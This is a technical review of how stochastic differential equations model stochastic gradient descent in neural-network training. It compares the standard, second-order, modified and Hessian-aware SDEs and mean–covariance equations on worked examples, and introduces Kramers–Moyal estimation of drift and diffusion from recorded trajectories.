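# Recovering stochastic differential equations from the training trajectories of neural networks

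## Stochastic gradient descent, stochastic differential equations and order parameters

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic method for training neural networks. A network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a loss measures how badly the network's outputs fit the data. To lower the loss, SGD repeatedly takes a random batch of examples, computes the direction in which the loss on that batch falls fastest, and moves the weights a short way in that direction. Because the batches are random, the path of the weights is also random, and two runs from the same starting point will drift apart.

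Physicists and probabilists commonly use stochastic differential equations (SDEs) to describe motion that combines systematic drift with random noise. Theorists have derived SDEs for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) from the loss and the data. Statisticians have methods for estimating an SDE that could have produced a recorded path. One could therefore test the derived SDEs by recording a training run, estimating an SDE from it and comparing the estimate with the prediction.

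### The SGD update

Write θ for the list of all the weights, η for the learning rate (a small number that sets the length of a step) and g for the gradient of the loss on the current batch. Step n of SGD is

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − η g(θₙ).

The minus sign is there because the gradient points uphill. The batch gradient splits into two parts,

g(θ) = ∇L(θ) + ξ,

where ∇L is the full gradient, the average over all the data, and ξ is the error that comes from looking only at a batch. Averaged over every batch that SGD might have drawn, ξ is zero. Its size depends on the batch. If Σ(θ) is the covariance of the gradient on a single example, then a batch of b independent examples has covariance C(θ) = Σ(θ)/b, the form that Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, use. Averaging b independent errors divides their variance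 by b, so a batch four times as large halves the typical error. C(θ) is the gradient-noise covariance.

The examples in a batch are usually drawn without repeats from a finite dataset, so they are not quite independent, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) therefore gives the 1/b rule only up to finite-population corrections. A batch that contains the whole dataset, for example, has no error at all. C also depends on θ and differs greatly between directions, as Huang and Deng (2026) stress in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*. Recovering the noise in SGD from data therefore means recovering a matrix-valued function of the weights.

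### An equation for one weight

Li, Tai and E (2015), in *Stochastic modified equations and adaptive stochastic gradient algorithms*, give an example small enough to work by hand. There is one weight, x, and there are two training examples, with losses (x − 1)² − 1 and (x + 1)² − 1. The average loss is x², with its minimum at zero and full gradient 2x. At each step SGD picks one of the two examples at random. One pulls x towards 1 and the other towards −1, so the batch gradient is 2x − 2 or 2x + 2. The error is ±2, with variance 4, and the update is

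xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − 2ηxₙ ± 2η.

With η = 0.005 and a starting point of x = 1, the systematic push (−0.01) and the random kick (±0.01) are equally large in the first step. Over 100 steps, the pushes all have the same sign and lower the average of x to about 0.37. The kicks mostly cancel, leaving a scatter around that average with a standard deviation of about 0.07. We treat pushes and kicks separately because they add up differently.

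The natural clock here is training time, t = ηn, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. A hundred steps at η = 0.005 make half a unit. Drift is the average change per unit of training time, given the present value. One step changes x by −2ηx on average and lasts η, so the drift is −2x. Diffusion is the variance that the random motion adds per unit of training time. One step adds 4η², so the diffusion is 4η. The corresponding SDE is

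dx = −2x dt + √(4η) dW,

in which W is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose change over a short time dt has mean zero and variance dt. With drift f and diffusion D, any one-variable equation of this kind reads dx = f(x) dt + √D(x) dW.

The same bookkeeping works for a whole network. One step has mean −η∇L and covariance η²C, and division by η gives

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(ηC(θ)) dW,

with a matrix square root and one Brownian motion per weight. This is the standard SDE. Its drift is minus the full gradient and its diffusion is ηC, an approximation that needs a small learning rate. Since C itself falls as 1/b, the strength of the noise goes as η/b.

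Conventions for diffusion vary. *From SGD to Spectra* (Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues, 2025) puts a factor of two under the square root, so its constant D is half of the diffusion above. It also counts time in steps. Here diffusion means the full variance per unit of training time, with no factor of one half, because a stray factor of two would invalidate a comparison between measured and predicted values.

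### The Fokker–Planck equation

An SDE describes a single random path. The Fokker–Planck equation describes the same process through the probability density p(x, t) of finding x at a given place at time t. In the form that the textbook by Särkkä and Solin (2019) proves, for one variable, it is

∂p/∂t = −∂(f p)/∂x + ½ ∂²(D p)/∂x².

The first term describes how the drift moves probability, which builds up wherever more flows in than out. The second term describes how probability spreads out, which happens faster where the diffusion is larger. The factor of one half is not included in D. For many weights, the first term becomes a sum over weights and the second becomes a sum over pairs of weights, with the entries of the diffusion matrix in place of D.

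In the one-weight example, the solution at each time t is a bell curve. Its mean is e^(−2t) when x starts at 1, and its variance is η(1 − e^(−4t)), which levels off at η. With η = 0.005, the mean drops below the standard deviation at t ≈ 1.33, or about step 265, when SGD goes from mostly descending to mostly jittering around the minimum. Li and colleagues used a slightly refined drift, −2(1 + η)x, and found that their predicted means and standard deviations agreed well with those of 5,000 SGD runs at this learning rate. The example is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which has a linear pull towards a centre and constant diffusion. It is one of the few SDEs with a simple exact solution, so it is often used as a test case.

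*Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) explains that the two descriptions are equivalent in the sense that a large collection of paths of the SDE reproduces p. As Li and colleagues point out, the Brownian motion in an SDE for SGD is unrelated to the batches drawn in a given run, so the SDE cannot retrace that run, but it can match the distribution over many runs. This is one reason why replicas, which are runs that start from the same weights and differ only in their batches, are such useful data.

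### Order parameters

This all works well with one weight. A network with a million weights has a drift with a million components, each a function of a million variables, and a diffusion matrix with about half a trillion distinct entries at every point. A training run follows a single path through the space of weights and may never return near any point on it. No realistic amount of recording would be enough to estimate such an equation, and the result would be too large for anyone to interpret.

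Researchers therefore follow a few summary quantities, which physicists call order parameters. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, note that practitioners already do this when they plot the loss or the correlation between a classifier and the truth. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a finite set of such quantities obeys its own system of differential equations, sometimes with noise, as the network grows. The most important condition here is closure, which means that the drift and diffusion of the chosen quantities depend, in the limit, only on those quantities. Closure can require many variables. Ben Arous and colleagues need 22 for a two-layer network that learns a noisy version of the XOR problem (answer yes if exactly one of two inputs is on). If closure fails, the order parameters can evolve differently from two moments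 in training at which they are identical, so an equation in the order parameters alone is incomplete.

Overlap with a teacher is the oldest of the three kinds of order parameter that recur in the evidence. In a teacher–student experiment, a fixed teacher network generates the correct answers, and SGD trains a student network to reproduce them. The overlap of a student unit with a teacher unit is the inner product of their weight vectors, scaled by the number of inputs. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) describes it as the similarity between the two units. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019) uses these overlaps, together with those between the student's own units, to give a complete description of how the student's error on new data changes. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (2026) extends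 the approach to a convolutional network, which slides one small filter across an image. Two matrices of overlaps suffice in that case when the number of inputs and the number of steps grow together.

A mode amplitude belongs to deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in a row with nothing nonlinear in between. The target is itself a matrix, and any matrix breaks up into singular components: pairs of an input direction v and an output direction u, each with a strength s, its singular value. The mode amplitude is w = uᵀ(W_L ⋯ W₁)v, the part of that component which the network's overall matrix already contains. It starts near zero and equals s once the network has learned the component. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found that with two weight matrices, uncorrelated inputs and suitable starting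 weights, each amplitude follows an equation of its own. In training time, and without noise, it is

dw/dt = 2w(s − w).

The solution is an S-shaped curve. From a starting value of 0.001, a component of strength 2 is half learned at t ≈ 1.9 and a component of strength 1 at t ≈ 3.5, so stronger components are learned first. We would hope to recover equations like this from data, because it has only two terms and its implications are easy to see.

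The singular values of a single weight matrix W can be computed from the saved weights alone, whereas overlaps and mode amplitudes require a known target, which is rarely available in real tasks. The singular values measure how strongly W stretches its input along its principal directions. *Dyson Brownian motion and random matrix dynamics of weight matrices during learning* (2024) derives a stochastic equation for their squares, which are the eigenvalues of WᵀW.

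### Itô's lemma

Suppose the weights follow an SDE with drift f and diffusion D, and let u(θ) be an order parameter. The ordinary chain rule would give u the drift ∇u·f. That is wrong in general. Itô's lemma, the chain rule for random paths, gives

du = [∇u·f + ½ tr(D ∇²u)] dt + (∇u)ᵀ √D dW,

where ∇²u is the matrix of second derivatives of u and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The diffusion of u can be read off from the last term as (∇u)ᵀ D ∇u. For the standard SDE the drift of u becomes

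−∇u·∇L + ½ η tr(C ∇²u).

The extra term comes from the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, which has to be kept on a random path because, as Särkkä and Solin explain, the square of the noise increment is of the same order as dt. On a smooth path the second-order term can be dropped, since the square of a small change is negligible next to the change itself.

In the one-weight example, let u = x², which is also the loss. Kicks of +k and −k are equally likely and cancel in x, but the average of (x + k)² and (x − k)² is x² + k², so symmetric noise increases u on average. Itô's lemma gives u the drift −4u + 4η, so the average loss settles at η. With the chain rule alone, the drift would be −4u and the average loss would decay to zero.

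The extra term depends on the curvature of u as a function of the weights. The overlap of a student unit with a fixed teacher unit is linear in the student's weights, so its second derivatives vanish and noise adds nothing to its drift. A squared length is curved in every direction, and its extra term is η times the sum of the noise variances of all the weights involved. Each contribution is tiny, but there can be millions. Ben Arous and colleagues show that when the learning rate shrinks at one critical rate as the network grows, this term survives in the limit and changes where training can come to rest. At smaller learning rates, it disappears. Olsen and colleagues describe how the extra drift for singular values includes a repulsion between neighbouring values. The measured drift of a singular value would therefore differ from the drift predicted by the gradient alone, even if the standard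 SDE were correct.

### Three separate questions

Equation discovery methods search for a short formula for the rate of change in recorded data, usually by selecting a few terms from a long list of candidates. A readable equation would help people understand trained networks by showing what drives learning at each stage and what the noise contributes, which a million-dimensional simulation does not show. Corlouer and colleagues add that understanding the learning algorithm's biases may be important for AI alignment and safety.

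It is easy to run together three questions that need different evidence.

An SDE may not describe SGD well, because SGD's steps have finite size and its noise might have memory or produce jumps too large for Brownian motion. *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion* (2024) observes that there is no obvious limit in which SGD becomes an SDE while the ratio of learning rate to batch size remains adjustable, because the noise vanishes when that ratio goes to zero and leaves an ordinary differential equation. One can still simulate a proposed SDE and check whether it behaves like the optimiser. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues, 2024) did this for Adam and related optimisers, which rescale each weight's step using past gradients, and its equations tracked real training on several architectures, including a transformer.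 This is good evidence that SDEs can be useful models of training, but weaker evidence about the individual terms, since quite different diffusion matrices could produce similar loss curves.

The standard formulas for estimating an SDE return a drift and a diffusion for any recorded path, including paths that no SDE generated. Testing whether they recover the correct terms when there is an SDE therefore requires data from a known equation, and the result depends on practical matters such as how often the weights are saved.

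At least in a small network, one can check whether the recovered terms equal the predicted ones, because both can be measured. One can compute the full gradient at a saved set of weights and estimate C by drawing many batches there without updating the weights. But a mismatch has more than one possible cause. In the one-weight example with η = 0.005, suppose someone records x every 100 steps and divides its average change by the elapsed training time. The estimated drift is about −1.27x instead of the true −2x, entirely because of the gap between recordings.

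## Theory: the drift and diffusion predicted for the weights

The standard SDE, with drift −∇L and diffusion ηC, comes from dividing the mean and covariance of one SGD step by the learning rate. This would be exact if the drift stayed constant during a step, but the SDE responds to the gradient at every moment, while SGD uses the gradient at its starting point for the whole step. Theorists have corrected for this difference in several ways that give different drifts and diffusions, so an equation recovered from a training run can be compared with several predictions.

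### Matching the moments of one step

Take a single weight θ, and write L′ and L″ for the first and second derivatives of the full loss. One step of SGD changes θ by Δ = −η(L′ + ξ). Averaged over batches,

E[Δ] = −ηL′ and E[Δ²] = η²(L′² + C),

since the mean square of a random quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance.

Now start an SDE with drift f and diffusion D at the same point and let it run for a time η. It moves by about ηf, and the drift changes by about ηff′ on the way, half of which counts on average. If D is proportional to η, then

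E[Δ] = ηf + ½η²ff′ + … and E[Δ²] = ηD + η²f² + …,

where the missing terms are of order η³. At lowest order the two sets of moments agree if f = −L′ and D = ηC, which is the standard SDE. The second moments then match completely to order η², squared gradient included. The first moments do not, because the mean of the SDE contains an extra ½η²L″L′. Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, carry out the same calculation for any number of weights.

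The recipe also works for other optimisers, though the resulting SDE can be quite different. SignSGD moves each weight by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. A noisy gradient often has the wrong sign, so in the SDE that Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues derive for SignSGD, noise slows the drift as well as adding diffusion. In the standard SDE for SGD, noise appears only in the diffusion.

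### Weak approximation

Since an SDE can match SGD only in distribution, the usual criterion is weak approximation. An SDE with solution X is a weak approximation of order α if, for every test function φ in a large class of smooth functions,

|E φ(θₙ) − E φ(X(ηn))| ≤ K η^α for all steps n up to T/η.

Here T is a fixed training time, and the constant K does not depend on η. The class includes all polynomials, so the means, variances and higher moments must agree to this accuracy. Halving the learning rate halves the bound for an approximation of order 1 and quarters it for one of order 2.

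Li, Tai and E prove that the standard SDE approximates SGD to order 1. Their proof replaces the SGD steps with stretches of the SDE, one at a time. If the moments of a single step are wrong by order η², the total error over T/η steps is of order η. The third moment of a step is of order η³, so the shape of the gradient noise hardly matters, and a Gaussian equation can describe SGD even though its noise isn't Gaussian.

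The theorem gives no value for K, which depends on T, φ, the number of weights and how smooth the loss is. It also assumes that the gradient on each batch changes at most in proportion to the distance the weights move. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021) point out in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)* that deep networks often violate this condition and that the proof covers only learning rates far smaller than those used in practice.

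The theory also assumes that batches are independent. In practice, people shuffle a finite dataset and go through all of it before reusing any example, so the next batch depends on which examples have already appeared. Perko (2025) explains in *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization* that the existing theory covers no version of this procedure. Perko proposes replacing Brownian motion with a path whose increments recur in each pass through the data, possibly in a different order, but does not prove that this approximates SGD.

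### The second-order SDE

The leftover term in the mean is easy to cancel by adding −½ηL″L′ to the drift. For many weights, the addition is −½η∇²L∇L, where ∇²L is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This happens to be the gradient of −¼η|∇L|², so the corrected equation is

dθ = −∇(L + ¼η|∇L|²) dt + √(ηC) dW.

The drift of the second-order stochastic modified equation descends the loss plus a penalty proportional to the squared norm of the loss gradient. Its diffusion is the same as in the first-order equation. Li, Tai and E prove that the second-order equation approximates SGD with weak order 2 in the learning rate.

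The one-weight example with loss x² shows how the second-order SDE improves on the standard one. If x starts at 1, the mean of SGD after one unit of training time is (1 − 2η)^(1/η). With η = 0.1, this is 0.107, compared with 0.135 for the standard SDE and 0.111 for the second-order one. Halving η to 0.05 reduces the error of the standard SDE from 0.028 to 0.014, and that of the second-order SDE from 0.0034 to 0.0009. SGD approaches the minimum faster than the standard SDE because it uses the gradient from the start of each step for the whole step, while the gradient in the SDE shrinks continuously as x does.

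### Comparison with gradient flow

Gradient flow, dθ/dt = −∇L, has no noise, yet it is also an approximation of order 1, as is any SDE with drift −∇L and a sufficiently smooth diffusion proportional to η. The order of accuracy therefore does not justify including the noise or choosing one covariance matrix over another. Comparing these equations requires the coefficient of η in each error, which Ankirchner and Perko (2024) compute in *A Comparison of Continuous-Time Approximations to Stochastic Gradient Descent*.

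Their main example is linear regression on fresh data. In the version with one weight, the target is the true weight times a random input, plus noise of variance σ². Let λ be the variance of the input, which is also the curvature of the loss, and let s be the initial distance from the true weight. The test function is the loss. Divided by η, the expected loss of SGD minus that of each approximation is, to leading order,

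- −½A for the standard SDE, with A = Tλ³s²e^(−2λT);
- −½A + N/b for gradient flow, where b is the batch size and N/b is the loss that gradient noise adds.

The term −½A comes from the finite steps, which lower the loss faster than a continuous path does. Gradient flow leaves out both this effect and the noise, which cause errors of opposite sign. When the batch is large enough that N/b is less than A, the two errors partly cancel and gradient flow predicts the loss better than the standard SDE. For normally distributed inputs, with all variances equal to 1 and s = 1, this happens for batches of 2 or more if T = 0.5, and for batches of 8 or more if T = 2. Starting at a distance of 0.1 with T = 0.5 raises the threshold to 87. So the SDE is better for small batches and for runs that spend much of their time fluctuating around the minimum, while gradient flow can be better for a short descent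 with large batches.

A cruder diffusion term can also improve predictions through the same kind of luck. Ankirchner and Perko consider an SDE whose diffusion is held constant at the value of ηC at the minimum. With normally distributed inputs, this SDE predicts the loss better than the standard SDE for every batch size above 1. The standard SDE does better for small batches when the inputs have heavy tails. They checked these results by simulation, with 100 million to 2 billion runs per estimate, and the second-order SDE was the most accurate in all six settings.

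This means that a good match to a loss curve is poor evidence for a particular diffusion. I would still not take this as support for gradient flow as a description of the noise, since gradient flow predicts that replicas never separate.

### The discrete Fokker–Planck equation

*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues, 2026) works in discrete time and derives how one step changes the probability density of the weights. If pₙ is the density after n steps, then pₙ₊₁(w) is the sum, over all starting points v, of pₙ(v) times the probability that a random batch moves the weights from v to w. This rule is exact for any learning rate, provided that the batches are independent.

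To turn the rule into something like a Fokker–Planck equation, take a test function φ of one weight and expand its value after a step:

φ(θₙ₊₁) = φ(θₙ) − ηφ′(L′ + ξ) + ½η²φ″(L′ + ξ)² − …

Averaging over batches turns (L′ + ξ) into L′ and (L′ + ξ)² into L′² + C. Averaging over pₙ and integrating by parts, which moves the derivatives from φ to the density, then gives

pₙ₊₁ − pₙ = η ∂(L′pₙ)/∂θ + ½η² ∂²[(C + L′²)pₙ]/∂θ² + O(η³).

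With many weights, C + L′² becomes the matrix C + ∇L∇Lᵀ. The Fokker–Planck equation of the standard SDE, multiplied by η to cover one step, is

η ∂p/∂t = η ∂(L′p)/∂θ + ½η² ∂²(Cp)/∂θ².

The standard SDE includes the gradient-noise covariance C but omits the squared gradient ∇L∇Lᵀ, although both terms are of order η². Ignashin and colleagues conclude that it is an inconsistent approximation at finite learning rates. They propose a modified SDE that keeps the usual drift but changes the diffusion to η(C + ∇L∇Lᵀ).

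The criticism compares the change over a whole step with a rate of change at one instant, so it needs some care. Over a whole step, the density of the standard SDE also changes by ½η²∂²p/∂t², which contains the missing squared gradient. This agrees with the moments above, where L′² appeared on both sides. The remaining difference, ½η²∂(L″L′p)/∂θ, is exactly the drift that the second-order SDE adds. The two groups have therefore found the same discrepancy, but their remedies are not interchangeable. The second-order SDE is more accurate over a fixed stretch of training, while the modified SDE is aimed at the long run, when the density has stopped changing in both descriptions.

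The discrepancy comes from making time continuous and has little to do with whether the noise is Gaussian. *Stochastic Modified Equations for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Infinite-Dimensional Hilbert Spaces* (2026) compares SGD with an SDE simulated in steps of length η and proves that the two agree to order 2. The simulated process has Gaussian noise, but like SGD it moves in a straight line during each step. The standard SDE runs in continuous time and has a first-order error.

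### A quadratic loss with random curvature

Ignashin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a loss that can be solved exactly. On each batch it is

L₀ + Gθ + ½Hθ²,

where G and H are independent Gaussian random numbers. G has mean 0 and variance d. H is the curvature on that batch, with mean λ and variance Γ. The full gradient is λθ, and the gradient-noise covariance is C = d + Γθ², which grows with distance from the minimum.

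One step of SGD takes θ to (1 − ηH)θ − ηG. Squaring and averaging gives a rule for the mean square M of θ:

Mₙ₊₁ = [(1 − ηλ)² + η²Γ]Mₙ + η²d.

If the bracket is less than 1, M settles at ηd/(2λ − ηλ² − ηΓ). For the standard SDE, Itô's lemma gives dM/dt = −2λM + η(d + ΓM), which settles at ηd/(2λ − ηΓ). The denominators differ by ηλ², which comes from the squared gradient.

Now let λ = 1, d = 1 and η = 0.5. If the curvature is the same on every batch (Γ = 0), the long-run variance is 0.5/1.5 = 0.333 for SGD and 0.5/2 = 0.25 for the standard SDE, which is an underestimate of a quarter.

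If the curvature has variance Γ = 3.5, the SDE predicts a variance of 0.5/(2 − 1.75) = 2. For SGD the bracket is 0.25 + 0.875 = 1.125, so the mean square grows by at least 12.5% per step and the variance diverges. A typical run still moves closer to the minimum, because the average of log|1 − ηH| is about −0.57 in this example and repeated multiplication by 1 − ηH therefore shrinks its distance. The variance diverges because of a few runs that draw a series of extreme batches, and an experiment with 50 replicas might not include one.

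The modified SDE gives the right answer in both cases, 0.333 and divergence. The second-order SDE does worse than the equation it was meant to improve. Its drift of −1.25θ pulls harder towards the minimum, which lowers the long-run variance with fixed curvature to 0.2. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the second-order SDE and the equation it was meant to improve both have errors of order η² in this variance. The second-order SDE's error is about twice as large when η is small.

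Near a minimum of a real network's loss, Ignashin and colleagues apply the same calculation along each eigenvector of the Hessian, where the curvature is λ. They assume that the variance of the gradient noise in each direction is roughly γλ, with γ constant, plus a small remainder. The variance of the weights then levels off at about ½ηγ in sharp directions, whatever their curvature, but keeps growing in proportion to training time in nearly flat ones. The standard SDE makes the same predictions when ηλ is small, so only the size of the plateau at larger learning rates distinguishes the two.

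### Putting the curvature into both terms

Li, Shen and colleagues (2024) show in *A Hessian-Aware Stochastic Differential Equation for Modelling SGD* that continuing the series to match third-order terms is impossible in general. At third order, there are more conditions than unknown functions in the drift and diffusion. They therefore drop the higher derivatives, keep only the terms that involve the gradient, the Hessian and the noise covariance, and sum the whole series.

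The result is simple when the Hessian and C have the same eigenvectors. Along a direction of curvature λ, define

a = −ln(1 − ηλ)/(ηλ).

The drift is then −a times the gradient, and the diffusion is ηC multiplied by a/(1 − ½ηλ). Both factors approach 1 as ηλ goes to zero. At ηλ = 0.5, the drift is 1.39 times that of the standard SDE, and the diffusion is 1.85 times as large.

For a quadratic loss with constant noise covariance, this SDE reproduces the distribution of SGD exactly at every step, including the variance of 0.333 above. The diffusion has to change along with the drift because noise enters an SDE continuously and the drift starts to shrink it immediately, whereas SGD adds its noise all at once at the end of a step. The SDE therefore needs more noise to reach the same variance.

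The formula breaks down when ηλ exceeds 1, because the logarithm of a negative number is complex. The underlying reason is that SGD then jumps across the minimum at every step, so its mean alternates in sign, which the mean of a one-variable SDE with linear drift cannot do. Li, Shen and colleagues extend their equation to complex numbers to cover this case. The extension is mathematically sound but awkward for anyone hoping to recover the equation from recorded weights.

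They also simulated SGD and the older SDEs on quadratic losses with a learning rate of 2.1. SGD moved away from a minimum, while the standard and second-order SDEs both stayed near it. At a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some direction, SGD escaped but the second-order SDE did not. The penalty ¼η|∇L|² increases from zero away from the saddle, and it outweighs the fall in the loss where the downward curvature is stronger than 2/η.

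### Equations for the mean and covariance

Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, do not look for an SDE. They follow the mean m and the covariance V of the weights across many replicas. (V is the spread of the weights and C is the noise in the gradient, so V can be large where C is small.)

With one weight, the derivation starts from a replica at a distance δ from the mean. Expand its full gradient around m:

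L′(m) + L″(m)δ + ½L‴(m)δ².

The average of δ is zero and the average of δ² is V, so the average gradient is L′(m) + ½L‴(m)V. This is the slope of an effective loss, L(m) + ½L″(m)V, with V held constant. Replicas in a sharp valley are spread partly up its walls, so their average loss is higher than the loss at their mean position, and the mean moves towards flatter regions.

For the covariance, let h be the curvature on the current batch. One step changes δ to about (1 − ηh)δ − ηξ. Squaring and averaging, and leaving out terms with third derivatives, gives

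(Vₙ₊₁ − Vₙ)/η = −2L″V + η⟨h²⟩V + ηC,

where the angle brackets are an average over batches and where C is taken at m. The first and last terms also appear in the standard SDE, and so does part of the middle one. The average ⟨h²⟩ is L″² plus the variance of the curvature across batches, and the variance part is there because gradient noise grows away from the mean, as in the random quadratic loss. Only ηL″²V is new, and it comes from squaring the systematic pull −ηL″δ.

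To get equations in continuous time, Schmid and Murray replace the difference between steps with ∂/∂t + ½η∂²/∂t², the first two terms of its Taylor series. Write 𝒟 for this operator. For many weights, with H the full Hessian at m and h the batch Hessian, the equations are

𝒟m = −∇[L(m) + ½tr(VH)],

𝒟V = −(VH + HV) + η⟨hVh⟩ + ηC + third-derivative terms.

The second time derivative in 𝒟 acts like a small mass. If V is zero, eliminating this derivative by approximation turns the first equation into the drift of the second-order SDE, so the new equations include the older correction.

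The new part, ηHVH for many weights, matters most in sharp directions. When each batch contains the whole dataset, C is zero, h equals H, and the right-hand side for V along a direction of curvature λ is λ(ηλ − 2)V. Any spread between runs shrinks if λ is below 2/η and grows if λ is above it, because each step then overshoots the minimum by more than the distance it started from. In the standard SDE, the corresponding term is −2λV, which shrinks the spread however large λ is. The second-order SDE has −(2λ + ηλ²)V and is even more stable.

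This matters in practice because, as Schmid and Murray note, networks trained by full-batch gradient descent typically end up with their largest curvature close to 2/η. In their equations, it can stay there because V grows when the curvature rises above 2/η, and the effective loss then pushes the mean towards flatter regions. This lowers the curvature, and V shrinks again.

Small batches lower the threshold because the curvature varies from batch to batch. If the curvature's relative variance across single examples is κ, the threshold becomes 2/(η(1 + κ/b)), apart from a small correction that involves third derivatives. For the random quadratic loss, this is the same condition that Ignashin and colleagues found. With λ = 1, Γ = 3.5 and η = 0.5, the threshold is 0.89, which is below the mean curvature of 1.

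These predictions rely on a Gaussian closure. The average gradient over the replicas depends on every moment of their distribution, and the equation for each moment involves higher ones. Schmid and Murray close the equations by neglecting terms of order V² and the third and higher cumulants, which are zero for a Gaussian. The approximation should hold while the replicas stay close together compared with the distance over which the gradient bends. It must fail once they have settled in different valleys, since one mean and one covariance cannot describe two clusters. The equations also require a lot of computation, because the covariance matrix has one row and one column per weight. Schmid and Murray tested networks with at most a few thousand weights and found that the predictions were good at low and moderate noise.

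### In defence of the standard SDE

These corrections are consistent with the standard SDE in the limit for which theorists derived it. As the learning rate goes to zero, the SDE's error over a fixed training time vanishes. Ignashin and colleagues say that their results concern finite steps and do not contradict this. In the quadratic example with fixed curvature, the SDE underestimates the long-run variance by a fraction ½ηλ. That fraction was a quarter with η = 0.5, but it would be half a percent with η = 0.01, which few experiments on neural networks could detect.

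For the SDE approximation to be accurate, ηλ must be small, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature in a given direction. A learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 150 give ηλ = 1.5, which is too large. For convex losses, Li, Shen and colleagues bound the error of the standard SDE by a multiple of ηλ and that of the second-order SDE by a multiple of η²λ², where λ is now the largest curvature anywhere. One network can have a few directions with ηλ near 2 and many with ηλ near 0, so the standard SDE could be excellent for most of its weights and useless for the sharpest directions.

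Li, Malladi and Arora give a more direct defence that does not need a tiny learning rate. Their algorithm takes steps of length η/l and amplifies the gradient noise to compensate. Each step combines the gradients of two independent batches, with weights ½(1 + √(2l − 1)) and ½(1 − √(2l − 1)). The weights add up to 1, so the mean gradient is unchanged, and their squares add up to l, so the noise covariance is l times as large. The diffusion is therefore unchanged, at (η/l) × lC = ηC. As l increases, the algorithm converges to the standard SDE for the original η, so one can check whether training changes as it approaches the SDE. Training changed little for common image classifiers at ordinary settings, but it changed clearly at a large learning rate and batch size.

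They also derive a condition, which one can check from a single run, that predicts such failures in networks with normalisation layers, where multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged. The gradient in such a network is perpendicular to the weight vector. By Pythagoras, a straight step of length r along the gradient therefore adds r² to the squared length of the weights, while gradient flow keeps their length constant. SGD lengthens the weights through both the gradient and the noise, but the SDE does so only through the noise. If the average squared gradient exceeds the total variance of the gradient noise once training with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, has reached equilibrium, SGD and the SDE must differ by a factor of more than √2 in the average squared weight norm, the average squared gradient or the noise variance. The squared gradient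 that Ignashin and colleagues emphasise has a visible effect here.

### Predictions that data could distinguish

An experimenter can best distinguish these SDEs along a sharp direction at a high learning rate. With η = 0.5 and a fixed curvature of 1, the drift is −θ in the standard SDE, −1.25θ in the second-order SDE and −1.39θ in the Hessian-aware one. With η = 0.01, the coefficients are −1, −1.005 and −1.005, which are too close to separate with any realistic amount of data.

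The spacing of the measurements also matters. Over a single step, the average change in the weights divided by η is −∇L by the definition of SGD, so an estimate from consecutive steps will return the standard drift even where the standard SDE predicts long-run behavior badly. Dividing the mean square of the change by η gives the modified diffusion, η(C + ∇L∇Lᵀ). Subtracting the squared mean first gives ηC, so two correct analyses of the same log could recover different diffusions.

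The last two columns of the table give the long-run variance in the random quadratic example, with λ = 1, d = 1 and η = 0.5. The Hessian-aware entries apply to a single direction with curvature λ, where a is defined as above.

| Description | Drift | Diffusion | Variance, fixed curvature | Variance, curvature variance 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, exact | – | – | 0.333 | diverges |
| Gradient flow | −∇L | 0 | 0 | 0 |
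| Standard SDE | −∇L | ηC | 0.25 | 2 |
| Second-order SDE | −∇(L + ¼η\|∇L\|²) | ηC | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| Modified SDE (Ignashin and colleagues) | −∇L | η(C + ∇L∇Lᵀ) | 0.333 | diverges |
| Hessian-aware SDE (Li, Shen and colleagues) | −a∇L | ηC · a/(1 − ½ηλ) | 0.333 | diverges |
| Mean and covariance equations (Schmid and Murray) | −∇[L + ½tr(VH)], for the mean | ηC at m, with η⟨hVh⟩ added to the growth of V | 0.333 | diverges |

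## Estimating drift and diffusion from recorded trajectories

Testing these predictions requires estimating the drift and diffusion from a training run rather than deriving them from the theory. Suppose we record one quantity x, such as a weight or an order parameter, every k steps, so that the sampling interval is Δ = kη in units of training time. This gives a list of values x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, and every estimate starts from the increments δᵢ = xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ.

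### The Kramers–Moyal estimator

The Kramers–Moyal coefficient of order m at a state x is the average of the m-th power of the increments that start at x, divided by the time elapsed:

M_m(x) = E[δᵐ | x] / Δ.

If the record comes from an SDE, M₁ tends to the drift and M₂ to the diffusion as Δ goes to zero. *Weak-Form Recovery of Stochastic Generators* (2026) describes these two limits as the standard way to recover an SDE from data. Some definitions also divide by m!, which makes the second coefficient half the diffusion used here.

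The simplest estimator applies the definition directly. It divides the range of x into bins and collects the increments that start in each bin. Their average divided by Δ estimates the drift in that bin, and the average of their squares divided by Δ estimates the diffusion. With several variables, the outer product δδᵀ replaces the square, and its (i, j) entry is the product of the increments of variables i and j.

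A narrow bin contains few increments, while a wide one averages over states with different drifts. A kernel eases this trade-off by using all the increments and giving more weight to those that start close to x. *Arctic bimodality reflects enhanced variability in the clear-cloudy transition rather than bistability* (2026), a climate study, uses a kernel because kernels handle sparse data better. Neither approach works well with many variables, since ten bins per variable make a million bins for six variables.

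Regression needs much less data. Write the drift as a combination of chosen functions, f(x) = α₁φ₁(x) + … + α_pφ_p(x), and pick the coefficients that minimise

Σᵢ [δᵢ/Δ − Σⱼ αⱼφⱼ(xᵢ)]².

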